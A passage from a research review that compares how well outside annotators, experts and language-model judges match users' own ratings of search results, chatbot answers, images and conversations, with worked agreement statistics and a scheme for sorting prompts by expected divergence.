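The queries weren't a fair sample of what people search for. The researchers told assessors that others would see their queries and encouraged them to leave out anything highly personal or confidential. The queries also had about half the rate of spelling errors found in a random sample of Google's US queries, perhaps because people submitted the corrected versions of queries they had mistyped.

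Other studies that rely on volunteers have the same problem. About 10% of the AltaVista users who saw Broder's pop-up survey answered it. Fewer than 1% of the queries in their answers were sexual, compared with about 12% in the search engine's log. Questions about health, money or relationships are probably also rarer among volunteered queries. The right answer to such questions often depends on the person's circumstances, so owners might have had a bigger advantage if the studies had included more of these questions. None of the studies can confirm that, because people hold back their private queries.

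Many judgments were also missing. The researchers could use a query only if its owner and at least one other assessor had completed the task, which left 39% to 55% of the queries, depending on the experiment. People who respond may be more careful than people who don't, or remember their queries better. Nonresponse is also a practical problem for any project that depends on authors, because an owner who drops out of a long study can't be replaced the way a hired annotator can.

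Chouldechova and Mease saw no way to trace the people behind queries in a search log and ask them for ratings, though Bing has since obtained labels from some real searchers. Their own experiments used the same results for everyone, but they expected query owners' ratings to become more important as search engines adapted results to each user's location and history. They thought outsiders' judgments of personalized results might be useless for many purposes. The same concern applies to a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

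### Can a model do better by watching the searcher?

More recent work asks searchers how useful they found each page they clicked, and tests whether a language model can predict their answers. Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document*, gave a model the text of the pages and the searcher's background and goal. The model also received the time spent on each page, the order of the clicks, and whether the searcher had searched again afterward. It first picked out the very useful pages, then the fairly useful ones from the rest, and then the somewhat useful ones. Its labels matched the searchers' own better than third-party annotators' labels did.

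Part of the model's success may come from this extra information. Someone who leaves a page after three seconds probably didn't find it useful, and a human annotator who knew how long the searcher stayed could draw the same conclusion.

Behavior is only of limited help, though. In *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) gave several models similar information, including the searchers' own satisfaction scores. The best correlation between a model's labels and the searchers' usefulness ratings was 0.38 on a dataset of long search sessions and 0.48 on one with shorter sessions. These were older and mostly small models, such as GPT-4o mini, so current ones may do better.

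The researchers also tested the model with less information. On the dataset with long sessions, GPT-4o mini's predictions of what searchers found useful reached a correlation of 0.36 when it had all the information. The correlation was still 0.32 when it had only the query, a description of each page and outside assessors' ratings of the page's relevance. It fell to 0.27 when data on the searcher's behavior replaced those ratings. The outside ratings thus helped the model more than a record of clicks and reading times did, although its predictions were far from accurate even with both.

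## Users and outside judges compared on chatbot answers

The best-known comparisons of chatbot users with outside judges come from websites where visitors vote on answers, and the results look reassuring at first. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter their own prompts and vote for one of two chatbots' answers, for a tie, or for "both are bad." To check the quality of the votes, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had Berkeley graduate students, whom they call experts, judge the same answers in 160 of these comparisons. The experts saw the prompt and both answers but not the models' names. The researchers told them to check facts with tools such as search engines, and the experts spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

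Each battle compared an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from a weaker model. Users and experts agreed on 72.8% to 83.1% of battles, and the two agreement rates between pairs of experts were 79.4% and 89.8%.

| GPT-4 Turbo against | Judges | Agreement | Rough chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Users and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Users and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
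| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Users and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Users and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

These percentages are less impressive when compared with the chance agreement in the last column. Users and experts mostly preferred GPT-4 Turbo. Against Llama, it won 81.2% of the time with users and 89.4% and 86.9% with the two experts, so they would often have agreed by chance. The chance figures are rough because they assume there were no ties, and Chiang and colleagues don't state how they counted ties in this comparison. On that assumption, always choosing GPT-4 Turbo would have matched users in 81.2% of the Llama battles, more often than either expert did. Cohen's kappa between users and experts, which corrects for chance agreement, would range from −0.07 to 0.42.

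Users and experts clearly agreed about which model was better overall. The figures are much weaker evidence that experts could tell when a particular user preferred the other model's answer.

Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, made a similar comparison with battles in which the user also uploads an image. Their experts were PhD students, and three of them labeled the same 100 battles. Excluding ties, users and experts agreed 72% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 77%. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. With a sample this small, the real gap between the two agreement rates could easily be zero or twice as large.

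Whether ties were counted made more difference here than who was judging. Ties also mattered in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, where leaving them out raised agreement between annotators from 47.4% to 65.1%. Figures that exclude ties are therefore not comparable with figures from other studies that include them.

Chou and colleagues also built two leaderboards, one from users' votes and one from 516 expert labels. Both used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength β and estimates the probability that chatbot A beats chatbot B as

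σ(β_A − β_B)

where σ is the same logistic function as in the InstructGPT formula. The rank correlation between the leaderboards was 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. That is high for judges who disagreed about more than a quarter of individual battles, but many of those disagreements cancel out. The models also ranged from GPT-4o to some much weaker ones, which almost anyone would have placed lower.

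### Agreement without knowing what the user wanted

In *VisionArena*, the experts agreed with each other only slightly more than with users. If they had often misread users in the same way, this difference should have been much larger, as it was for the outsiders who labeled search queries. The small difference is some evidence that the experts made few shared mistakes about what users wanted. But what users wanted may have been easy to understand on these websites.

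Many of the prompts are probably tests, since Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who want to try out the latest models. If a visitor types a riddle to see which model can solve it, an outside expert has all the information needed to judge the answers. Chou and colleagues found that people asked for more captions, jokes and creative writing in battles, and for more help with homework, code and diagrams when they chatted with a single model. They suspect that people in the second group were using the free models for everyday tasks. A person with high blood pressure asking about coffee is also more likely to be in that group, which neither comparison covered.

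The fact-checking on Chatbot Arena also makes the gap between users and experts hard to interpret. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of it to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If they are right, the gap mainly measures how well users judge correctness. Experts could have been better than users at spotting errors but worse at knowing what the users wanted, and a single agreement figure can't separate the two.

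Users and experts may also simply like the same kind of answer. To measure the pull of style, Chou and colleagues added terms for features such as length to the Bradley-Terry model:

σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

z is the normalized difference in length between the two answers, and γ measures how much length affects the vote. The researchers estimated γ at 0.27 overall, 0.19 for homework and 0.46 for captions. If two equally strong chatbots give answers that differ in length by one unit of z but are otherwise similar in style, the longer answer wins about 61% of the time for captions and about 55% for homework. Longer captions may also contain more useful detail, so this doesn't prove that users reward padding. The researchers didn't estimate γ for experts, but if experts also like longer captions, they will often agree with users without knowing anything about those users.

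An experiment with GPT-4 suggests that the general appeal of a response can account for much of the agreement between outside judges and users. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave the model a profile of a real person and two chatbot responses, and asked which one that person preferred. The people came from PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. With no ties allowed, GPT-4 was right about 73% of the time, whether it had the full profile or only the least important detail in it. It must have relied mostly on the responses, and hardly at all on who the person was.

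Outsiders did worse when the task was to predict a person's opinions. In the same paper, human annotators read profiles of people who had taken part in US opinion surveys and predicted which of two answers each person had given. The majority vote of three annotators was right on 190 of 300 questions (63.3%), and GPT-4 was right on 187. Random guessing would get about 150 right. The profiles may partly explain the low scores, since it is hard to predict what someone likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor.

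Image generation is a useful contrast to test prompts because people often have a particular picture in mind. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a website where users described an image, saw two attempts, and chose one or declared a tie. The researchers' friends and colleagues then tried to predict the users' choices. They scored one point for a match, half a point if only one of the two had chosen a tie, and nothing otherwise. They averaged 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, only about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score.

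Kirstain and colleagues point out that the outsiders didn't know the user's "context, idea, and motivation." Their scoring program, PickScore, also lacked this information, but it reached 70.5% after training on more than 580,000 examples of users' choices, presumably by learning what users of the site generally like. Some of the remaining error may also come from users' own inconsistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a 68% repeat rate, though from only ten people judging text.

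### Satisfaction with a whole conversation

Outsiders have more trouble rating how satisfied a user was with a conversation. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues recruited 51 people at a Chinese university to ask questions they wanted answered. Another 25 played the search system, looking things up and replying by text. After each of the 1,131 conversations, held between November 2021 and January 2022, the user rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4. Three outsiders, told to put themselves in the user's position as much as possible, then read the whole conversation and gave their own ratings.

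These ratings have no ties, but agreement depends a lot on how finely the scale divides satisfaction. When all three outside judges gave the same rating, the user had given that rating too in 61.7% of conversations. This rose to 90.8% after the researchers merged the grades into "satisfied" (3 or 4) and "not satisfied" (0 to 2). When the judges split two against one on the merged scale, the user agreed with the majority 63.8% of the time.

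Chu and colleagues conclude that majority voting may not suit this kind of task and that minority opinions deserve attention. The second point is reasonable, but the split doesn't show that the minority knew something special. Suppose each outsider independently matches the user with probability q. In a two-to-one split, the probability that the majority is right is

q²(1 − q) / [q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)²] = q

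The majority is then no more reliable than one outsider working alone, because one of its two votes cancels the dissenting vote. We would expect a 63.8% success rate if each outsider matched the user about 64% of the time. The majority is still the better guess, but a project should treat such a label as very uncertain.

The researchers also tried to improve the ratings by getting the outsiders to agree. The outsiders first reconsidered disputed ratings alone, then saw each other's ratings, and finally met to discuss them. With only the top two grades merged, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, rose from 0.12 to 0.48 after the first two rounds and to 0.99 after the discussion. But their combined rating matched the user's about as often as before, on 61.6% of conversations at the start, 64.2% after the first two rounds and 62.9% after the discussion.

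Some users may be harsher graders than others, so Chu and colleagues also took pairs of conversations that the same user had rated differently. The outsiders' original ratings ranked each pair in the same order as the user 71% to 77% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. Discussion didn't improve this either.

When outsiders and users disagreed sharply, the outsiders had usually missed the user's dissatisfaction. The researchers examined 33 conversations where the two ratings differed by at least two points, and the user was less satisfied in 29 of them. Users most often complained that replies were too short to be useful, and next most often that they were too long. Two users complained about slow replies, which are easy to overlook when reading a finished transcript. A person played the part of the system, so complaints about a modern chatbot might differ,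 but people probably still disagree about how long an answer should be.

Reading a transcript may also give a different impression from taking part in the conversation. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), Numaya, Moriya and colleagues studied whether people like chatbots that talk as they do. Online workers exchanged about 20 messages per conversation with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, discussing either an emotional experience they described or an assigned topic, such as the piano. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they liked the conversation and how similar the chatbot's style was to their own. For 96 of the 314 conversations, three outsiders read the text and answered the same questions as if they were the user.

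| Correlation | Emotional conversations | Topic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User's style rating and user's liking | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Outsiders' style rating and user's liking | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| Outsiders' style rating and user's style rating | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| Outsiders' liking and user's liking | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Similar style seems to matter a great deal when judged by the users' ratings alone, but there is almost no relationship when the outsiders' style ratings are used. In one conversation about doing taxes, the chatbot kept adding "huh?" to its replies, while the user started out more formal and then loosened up. The outsiders rated the similarity of the two styles 4, 4 and 5, but the user rated it 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user may have disliked having to adapt, while the outsiders noticed that the two styles had ended up alike.

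It isn't clear that the users were better judges of style, though. Users who enjoyed a conversation may have rated everything about it highly. How much they liked it was strongly correlated with how empathetic they found the chatbot in the emotional conversations (0.74) and how engaging they found it in the topic conversations (0.80). The outsiders also agreed poorly with each other, which would weaken any correlation with their ratings. The study is better evidence that outsiders couldn't tell how much users liked a conversation than that they misjudged its style.

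### Judges that don't see the user's complaint

Users sometimes explain what was wrong with an answer in their next message. Someone who asked for a chart might add, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" An annotator or model judge shown only the original request lacks this kind of information. Researchers disagree about how useful such messages are.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took conversations in which users had complained about an answer. They had GPT-4o mini write two new answers, one from the original request alone and one from the request, the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the answer written with the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

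Liu and colleagues also trained small models on the new answers. Compared with training on answers written from the request alone, using the complaints improved scores or left them about the same on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but lowered them on WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions. The researchers describe user feedback as noisy and their results as mixed.

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argued that the problem lies in the judging. Their experiment on real conversations went as follows:

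1. A language model searched the conversations for messages in which users reacted to an answer, and the researchers discarded the praise.
2. Gemini 3 Flash kept only complaints that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, which was about 48% of them.
3. A model revised the original answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. The researchers did this with a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B.
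4. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the complaint and decided whether each revision had dealt with it.
5. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, and chose one or called a tie.

In the last step, the judge usually preferred the revision made without the complaint. For the large model, it chose that revision 55.4% of the time and the one made with the complaint 32.5% of the time; the rest were ties. This preference wouldn't be a mistake if both revisions had fixed the problem, so the researchers then looked only at cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed it.

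| Model revising the answer | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Cases fixed only with complaint | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 215 | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 274 | 54.0% |

Ties made up only 3.3% and 5.5% of these verdicts, so how they were counted doesn't explain the result. In 62.8% of cases for the large model, the judge preferred the answer that hadn't fixed the problem.

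In a cleaner version of the test, the researchers planted errors in answers to difficult prompts, such as code that deletes every user account instead of only the inactive ones. The judge preferred the only corrected answer 54.6% of the time for the large model and about 81% for the small one. But when the judge compared an original answer with its corrupted copy, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time, so it could evidently spot most of the errors when nothing else differed. Revisions differ in many ways, and the researchers found that those made without feedback contained a larger share of style changes. They think the judge was rewarding polish and missing the error.

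The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the table suggests. Human annotators labeled 65 real examples to check the verdicts from step 4, and their kappa with the model was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors. Raw agreement may have been higher, but a kappa this low gives little reason to trust the model's decisions about which real answers were fixed.

Mistakes in that step matter a lot because the researchers selected cases where the two revisions got different verdicts. Suppose both revisions had fixed the problem in 700 of the 1,000 real cases, and the model wrongly failed one good revision in ten. Then about 63 of those pairs (700 × 0.9 × 0.1) would be among the 215 cases by mistake, and the judge could reasonably prefer either answer in them. The researchers also didn't have people check the comparisons in step 5, because a small trial showed this was too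 difficult. The answers were long and the topics needed a wide range of expertise.

The users who complained also never saw the revisions. A revision can address a complaint and still be worse overall, so we don't know how often these users would have disagreed with the judge.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues still make a good case that complaints contain useful information, especially with the planted errors, where it is much clearer which answer is right. Their explanation also fits the drop from 48% to 19% that Liu and colleagues found when the reward model wasn't given the complaint, but it doesn't explain why answers written with the complaint won only about half the time when the reward model was given it. The newer study also involved no training, so it doesn't show whether complaints make good training data. The lower WildBench scores could reflect another judging error, since GPT-4 did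 the scoring, or real harm from training a model to guess at unstated wishes when the instructions are already clear.

Some of the noise may come from how the complaints are found, since a program can misread even a clear message. When Liu and colleagues tested their automatic method on fully labeled conversations, about 39% of the messages it flagged as feedback weren't feedback, and it missed about 64% of those that were.

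The filter in step 2 also removed the complaints an outsider would find hardest to predict. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should have been vegan, Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat that as a personal preference and exclude it. The problems the judge missed were therefore ones that would matter to anyone who asked the question, and the experiment doesn't measure how often the judge would miss a need that only the user knew about.

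## Sorting tasks by how far annotators and users diverge

Outside experts matched Chatbot Arena users fairly often, but strangers did badly at naming the emotions people had expressed in their own posts. A project can often predict which of these results its labels will resemble by looking at its prompts before paying for any labels. If the labels are supposed to represent what the prompts' authors would prefer, five questions help:

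1. Is there a checkable answer? If a test, a calculation or a good source can settle the matter, an author and an annotator who both check will usually agree.
2. Does the prompt state the need? One way to tell is to imagine two different people sending exactly the same words. If they would want different answers, the prompt leaves out something important.
3. Does success depend on the author's circumstances or taste? Circumstances are facts, such as a deadline or a medical condition, that the author could add in a sentence. Taste is harder to put into words.
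4. Does judging need expertise? If it does, an untrained author can be wrong, and a trained annotator may have good reason to disagree.
5. Does the effect appear only in use? If it does, anyone who rates the answer beforehand is partly guessing.

Annotators and users should diverge most when success depends on circumstances or tastes that the prompt doesn't mention, because annotators have no information about them. They can also diverge more when a response takes expertise to judge or its effects appear later, but the user's own judgment is less reliable in those cases, so a large disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the annotator is wrong.

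Two people can answer these questions separately for a sample of prompts and then discuss their disagreements. They should do this before reading any responses to the prompts, because a response that confidently adopts one interpretation can make an ambiguous prompt look clear.

### Five prompts

Suppose a project has five prompts. Someone asks what year the original Vienna State Opera House was finished. A programmer pastes in a function that crashes when a list is empty and asks for a fix. A job applicant pastes in an advertisement and asks for a cover letter. Someone wants a poem for a friend's fortieth birthday, and someone else asks what to do about a sister who has stopped speaking to them.

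| Prompt | Checkable answer? | Need stated? | Circumstances or taste? | Expertise? | Only in use? | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera house | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Small |
| Bug fix | Mostly | Mostly | A little | Yes | Partly | Small to medium |
| Cover letter | Partly | Partly | Yes | Some | Yes | Medium |
| Poem | No | No | Yes | A little | Yes | Large |
| Family quarrel | No | No | Yes | Some | Yes | Large |

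An annotator who looks up the opera house can judge the date as well as the person who asked. The two might still disagree about whether the answer should include some history, but probably not often.

For the bug fix, the annotator can run the new function on an empty list and see whether it still crashes. Choosing between two working fixes is harder. One might return nothing for an empty list and the other might show an error message, and the programmer knows which the rest of the program expects.

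An annotator can see whether the cover letter responds to the advertisement, but the applicant knows whether it is accurate and sounds like them. If the applicant had also pasted in a résumé, the annotator could check the facts, and the predicted gap would be smaller. Two requests for a cover letter can therefore belong in different groups, so sorting should be done prompt by prompt. Neither of them knows whether the letter will win an interview, and a recruiter might predict that better.

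With the poem, the annotator doesn't know whether the friend would laugh at a joke about turning forty. The user who wrote the prompt has a better idea but is guessing too, so the annotator is predicting the user's guess about how the friend would react.

The annotator judging advice on the family quarrel has only one side's brief account of a relationship that may go back decades. The prompt's author knows far more, but may prefer whichever answer takes their side, and can't tell whether the advice works until they have tried it. Their judgments will probably diverge widely, but if the project is meant to serve the author's interests, it shouldn't count every disagreement as the annotator's mistake.

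### Questions with one answer and questions with many

Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016) compared two types of task directly in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*. Twenty people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, each described two real searches of their own. One was closed, meaning it probably had a single clear answer, and the other was open, meaning the searcher would probably have to combine several sources. The closed searches included the date of the Vienna opera house, and the open ones included the causes of the 2008 recession.

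Participants then judged whether 15 web pages were relevant to each of six searches, two of their own and four by other people. For each of eight closed and eight open searches, the researchers could compare the searcher's judgments with those of five outsiders. Outsiders matched the searcher on 84% of judgments for closed searches and 75% for open ones.

Part of this difference comes from the mix of pages. The searcher and the outsider both rejected 57% of pages for closed searches, compared with 37% for open ones, and pages that everyone rejects may be easy to judge. Among pages that at least one of them accepted, both accepted 62% for closed searches and 61% for open ones, so the closed searches had almost no advantage. But this measure leaves out correct rejections, which are also part of the job. Cohen's kappa, which includes them and corrects for chance, is roughly 0.63 for closed searches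 and 0.50 for open ones when calculated from the researchers' breakdown. The size of this remaining difference is uncertain because there were only eight searches of each type.

These outsiders also had much more information than most annotators get. The searchers' descriptions averaged 86 words and covered the question, the situation behind it and what would make a page relevant. Outsiders who saw only a short search query could hardly tell whether the searcher wanted one specific fact. The 84% and 75% figures therefore apply better to prompts that explain what the user needs than to prompts that don't.

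Neither outsiders' knowledge of a topic nor their interest in it predicted how often they matched the searcher. This suggests that a good description can make up for not knowing the subject, at least when judging whether a page is relevant. But the outsiders' median rating of their own knowledge was 1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and few rated themselves near the top, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit from expertise. No one in the study had to judge whether the pages were correct.

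A majority vote of the five outsiders in Wakeling and colleagues' study matched the searcher 79% of the time, the same as the average individual outsider. Voting would have helped if the outsiders' errors had been independent, so they must often have made the same mistakes. In interviews, participants said they had trouble deciding how literally to take other people's descriptions. One accepted a page about two films because it looked useful, although it lacked the release dates the searcher wanted. Searchers sometimes also considered whether a page told them anything new, which outsiders couldn't know.

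### Several tasks in one study

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers use four early language models for five tasks. The strongest evidence of a gap between users and outsiders comes from summaries. Users corrected each model's summaries of news articles, then rated how helpful the model had been. They rated TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3, as the most helpful and changed its summaries least. Outsiders preferred the summaries from TextBabbage, a smaller model, even though users had changed those most. Outsiders judged 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's.

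TextBabbage copied much more of its wording from the articles, which helps with consistency but doesn't necessarily make a good first draft. The two groups also answered different questions, with users saying how much a model had helped them and outsiders rating the summaries for consistency, relevance and coherence. The result shows that outsiders' quality ratings can favor a different model from the one users find most useful, but not that outsiders would have misjudged usefulness if asked about it.

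Users were happiest with the metaphors they wrote with TextDavinci, while third-party annotators gave those metaphors one of the two lowest overall scores. None of these differences between models was statistically significant, so they only weakly suggest that the two groups diverge on creative work.

Crossword puzzles have checkable answers, and users' judgments of the models were sometimes wrong. Users found TextBabbage easier and more enjoyable to use than two of the other models, but people working with it solved the fewest clues. When an answer key exists, a project measuring correctness should use it instead of asking users or annotators.

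Lee and colleagues assigned the tasks, so the users had no private need for the results. Someone who has to summarize an article for their own boss would know things about the job that no outsider could see, and annotators and users might then diverge more.

### Code

Programming answers should be fairly easy for outsiders to judge because they can run the code, but there is little direct evidence. The closest comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites where the asker can mark one answer as accepted and other visitors can vote on all of them. In *ColdRoute*, Sun, Vishnu and colleagues (2018) looked at questions with at least five answers on eight of these sites. About 70% of the accepted answers were also the highest-voted, and about 95% were among the top three. Picking an answer at random would find the accepted one at most 20% of the time.

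The 70% figure is probably too high as a measure of independent agreement. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites research showing that accepting an answer leads other people to vote for it, even over one that previously had a similar or higher score. The network also covers many subjects besides programming, and many voters may have had the same problem as the person who asked.

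Askers and voters may also both prefer long answers. In one set of questions from Stack Overflow, the network's programming site, the accepted answer was the longest 63% of the time, according to *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026). This doesn't prove bias, since longer answers may well be more complete. But an accepted answer can solve the asker's problem and still be unsafe. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* also reports that the "accepted" mark has misled people into using insecure code. For a bug fix in code that handles passwords, a security expert's opinion may be worth more than the prompt author's.

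There is even less evidence about coding agents, which carry out a programming task over many steps. *SWE-chat* (2026) studied real users' sessions with such agents, but the researchers themselves rated whether the sessions succeeded and measured how well they agreed with each other. An outsider reading a session can see whether the tests passed, but may not know whether the user kept the code.

### Creative writing

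Annotators have more trouble standing in for users who can't explain their taste, because even a detailed prompt leaves the annotator guessing. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's taste written criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields and real decisions about them, such as which code changes a project accepted or which stories readers voted for. For each task, they compared two ways of predicting the decisions. One used scores on written criteria and automatic checks, and the other also let a model learn directly from the texts and decisions.

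In code, mathematics, journalism and law, criteria and checks captured at least 85% of the preference that the researchers could predict. In creative writing and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. The 85% figure seems to apply to whole fields, since on individual software tasks they fell short by 8% to 28%. It is apparently somewhat harder to explain what makes a story good than what makes a code change good.

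These decisions came from editors, voters and other judges, so the study measured a group's shared taste. Spangher and colleagues treat personal preference as part of the noise. An annotator judging the birthday poem would face both problems, because good poems are hard to define and this friend might not like even a good one.

*CreativityPrism* (2025) dropped story-writing questions from one of its creativity tests after annotators found them very subjective to judge. This shows that annotators struggled with the task, but not how often they would have disagreed with the person who wrote the prompt.

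The best direct comparison on creative work involves images. Outsiders scored 68% at predicting users' choices, not far above guessing. Kirstain and colleagues note that users can have incomplete ideas for images and can leave details out of their prompts. Their scoring program, which beat the outsiders, sometimes chose the more attractive image over the one that matched the prompt better. General appeal therefore seems to help predict what users choose, but it won't help much with a poem if the user cares most about a private joke.

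### When the answer depends on who is asking

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, studied writing research reports for a particular reader, a task that depends heavily on the user. Their tool builds a profile of the reader's interests from papers the reader chooses, suggests ways to adapt the report, and then writes it. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer science researchers tried the tool on their own questions and judged the profiles, suggestions and reports. They were satisfied with 73% of what they judged.

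The researchers then tested whether four language models could predict these verdicts. The models saw the same material as the users, along with a definition of the possible problem and six examples. For every output a user disliked, the test included two the same user liked. Always answering "liked" would therefore be right two thirds of the time, and none of the models did significantly better.

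This is a poor result, but it doesn't prove that the models' predictions were no better than chance. Suppose a model caught half of the disliked outputs and wrongly flagged a quarter of the liked ones. It would also be right two thirds of the time, but its kappa would be 0.25, above the 0 expected from chance. Balepur and colleagues also used ready-made models and acknowledge that a different prompt or further training might help.

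The users' complaints fit the sorting questions fairly well. Users often said reports were too vague, used the wrong format or ignored something they had asked for. An outsider could notice an ignored request, but how much detail is enough depends on what the reader already knows. Some benefits were also hard for users to judge during an interview, such as whether the tool would save them time. No human outsiders judged the reports, so the study can't show whether a colleague of the user would have done better than the models.

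There is reason to be careful about using a language model to answer the sorting questions, even when a project has thousands of prompts. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used a model to extract facts about real chatbot users from their conversations, such as "user is a Java developer," and paired these with prompts from another collection. Three human annotators and five models then labeled whether each fact should affect the answer to the prompt. Each human marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a basic factual question.

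The test compared models with users who hadn't written the prompts. It didn't compare either group with the people who had, so nobody could say which facts the person asking would have wanted the chatbot to consider. The models agreed with each other more than the humans did (average kappas of 0.60 and 0.43), but that doesn't mean they were more accurate.

If the humans were closer to the truth, a model sorting prompts would put too many in the group that depends on personal circumstances. The same tendency might have inflated Malaviya and colleagues' estimate that over half of their test queries needed more context, since language models made that judgment too. Models can also invent circumstances. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a model read a prompt about a fictional cover letter and inferred that the user had five years of marketing experience. People should therefore check a sample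 of any model's sorting by hand.

### What gap to expect

Few studies compare types of task within one design. Besides the comparison of closed and open searches, Numaya and colleagues found that outsiders judged chatbot users' enjoyment more accurately in conversations about assigned topics than in those about emotional experiences. This fits the prediction that personal matters are harder for outsiders to judge, but the study was small. Most other contrasts come from separate studies with different judges, scales and rules for ties, so the gap between 84% for web pages and 68% for images does not measure the difference between the two tasks.

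Whatever the task, agreement also depends on how similar the answers are. If a prompt's author and an annotator each have an independent 90% chance of picking the better of two answers, they will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If the answers are closer and that chance falls to 60%, they will match only 52% of the time, even if the annotator understands the author perfectly. An annotator and an author can therefore agree less often about two nearly identical bug fixes than about a lovely poem and a terrible one.

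The gaps in the table apply when the answers differ noticeably and annotators see only the prompt. They are predictions about which tasks to worry about most, and a project's own data should take precedence.

| Type of task | Expected gap | Reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question with a clear need | Small | Both people can check the same answer | Moderate, mostly from judgments of web pages |
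| Bug fix or other code | Small to medium | Tests show whether it runs, but not everything the program needs | Weak, because votes follow the asker's choice |
| Open-ended research | Medium, or large if personalized | The right detail depends on what the reader knows | Moderate for web pages, weak for personalized reports |
| Cover letter or other practical writing | Medium | The facts may be visible, but the author's goals and voice often aren't | Weak, from summaries that users and outsiders judged differently |
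| Poem, story or image | Large | Taste is personal and hard to describe | Moderate for images, weak for writing |
| Personal advice | Large | The prompt omits most of the situation, and results come later | Weak, from emotion labels and ratings of emotional conversations |

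## Choosing annotators and telling them what the user wanted

Before labeling starts, a project team that expects annotators to disagree with users can choose annotators who stand in for users better and tell the annotators more about what each user wanted.

The best evidence on whom to choose comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Thomas and colleagues describe how Bing had real searchers tag results for their own searches as good, neutral or bad, at or near the time of searching. Many were Microsoft employees and contractors doing their normal work, and others were members of the public who sent feedback. The tags yielded about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other. Microsoft could then check how often each kind of annotator scored the preferred result higher.

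| Annotators | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost | Relative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | (baseline) | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers, trained and closely supervised | +19% | 5 | 1/15 |
| Employees, mostly scientists and engineers | +24% | 8 | 1/100 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 |

Only the searchers' own labels could have shown this. Suppose crowd workers match searchers on 70% of pairs, a model matches them on 90%, and their errors are independent. The model will agree with a crowd worker on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of pairs. A company that treated the crowd's labels as correct would conclude that the model was wrong on about a third of pairs. If crowd workers tended to share mistakes, a second crowd worker could easily score higher than the model against those labels.

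GPT-4 had an advantage in this comparison, because Bing's engineers tried many prompts and kept the one that best matched searchers' judgments. A prompt chosen this way can win by luck, so Thomas and colleagues checked for this on TREC-Robust, a public collection of search topics whose authors had judged the documents themselves. They split 3,000 judgments in half at random 1,000 times. Each time, the prompt that did best on one half also beat the plainest prompt on the other half.

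The gain from choosing a prompt was real, but the result applies only to GPT-4 with a carefully chosen prompt. On the public collection, Cohen's kappa between GPT-4 and the people who wrote the topics ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 prompts. Rewording the best prompt gave values from 0.50 to 0.72, with no obvious reason for the differences. A team that writes a single prompt and never checks it against users' own judgments can't know where in that range its prompt falls.

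The Bing figures are also relative, so they don't show how often anyone matched the searchers. The employees may have benefited from judging searches by other employees. Bing's test searches came with written descriptions of what the searcher needed, and Thomas and colleagues expect labels to be less accurate for ordinary queries, which have none.

### Specialists and people like the users

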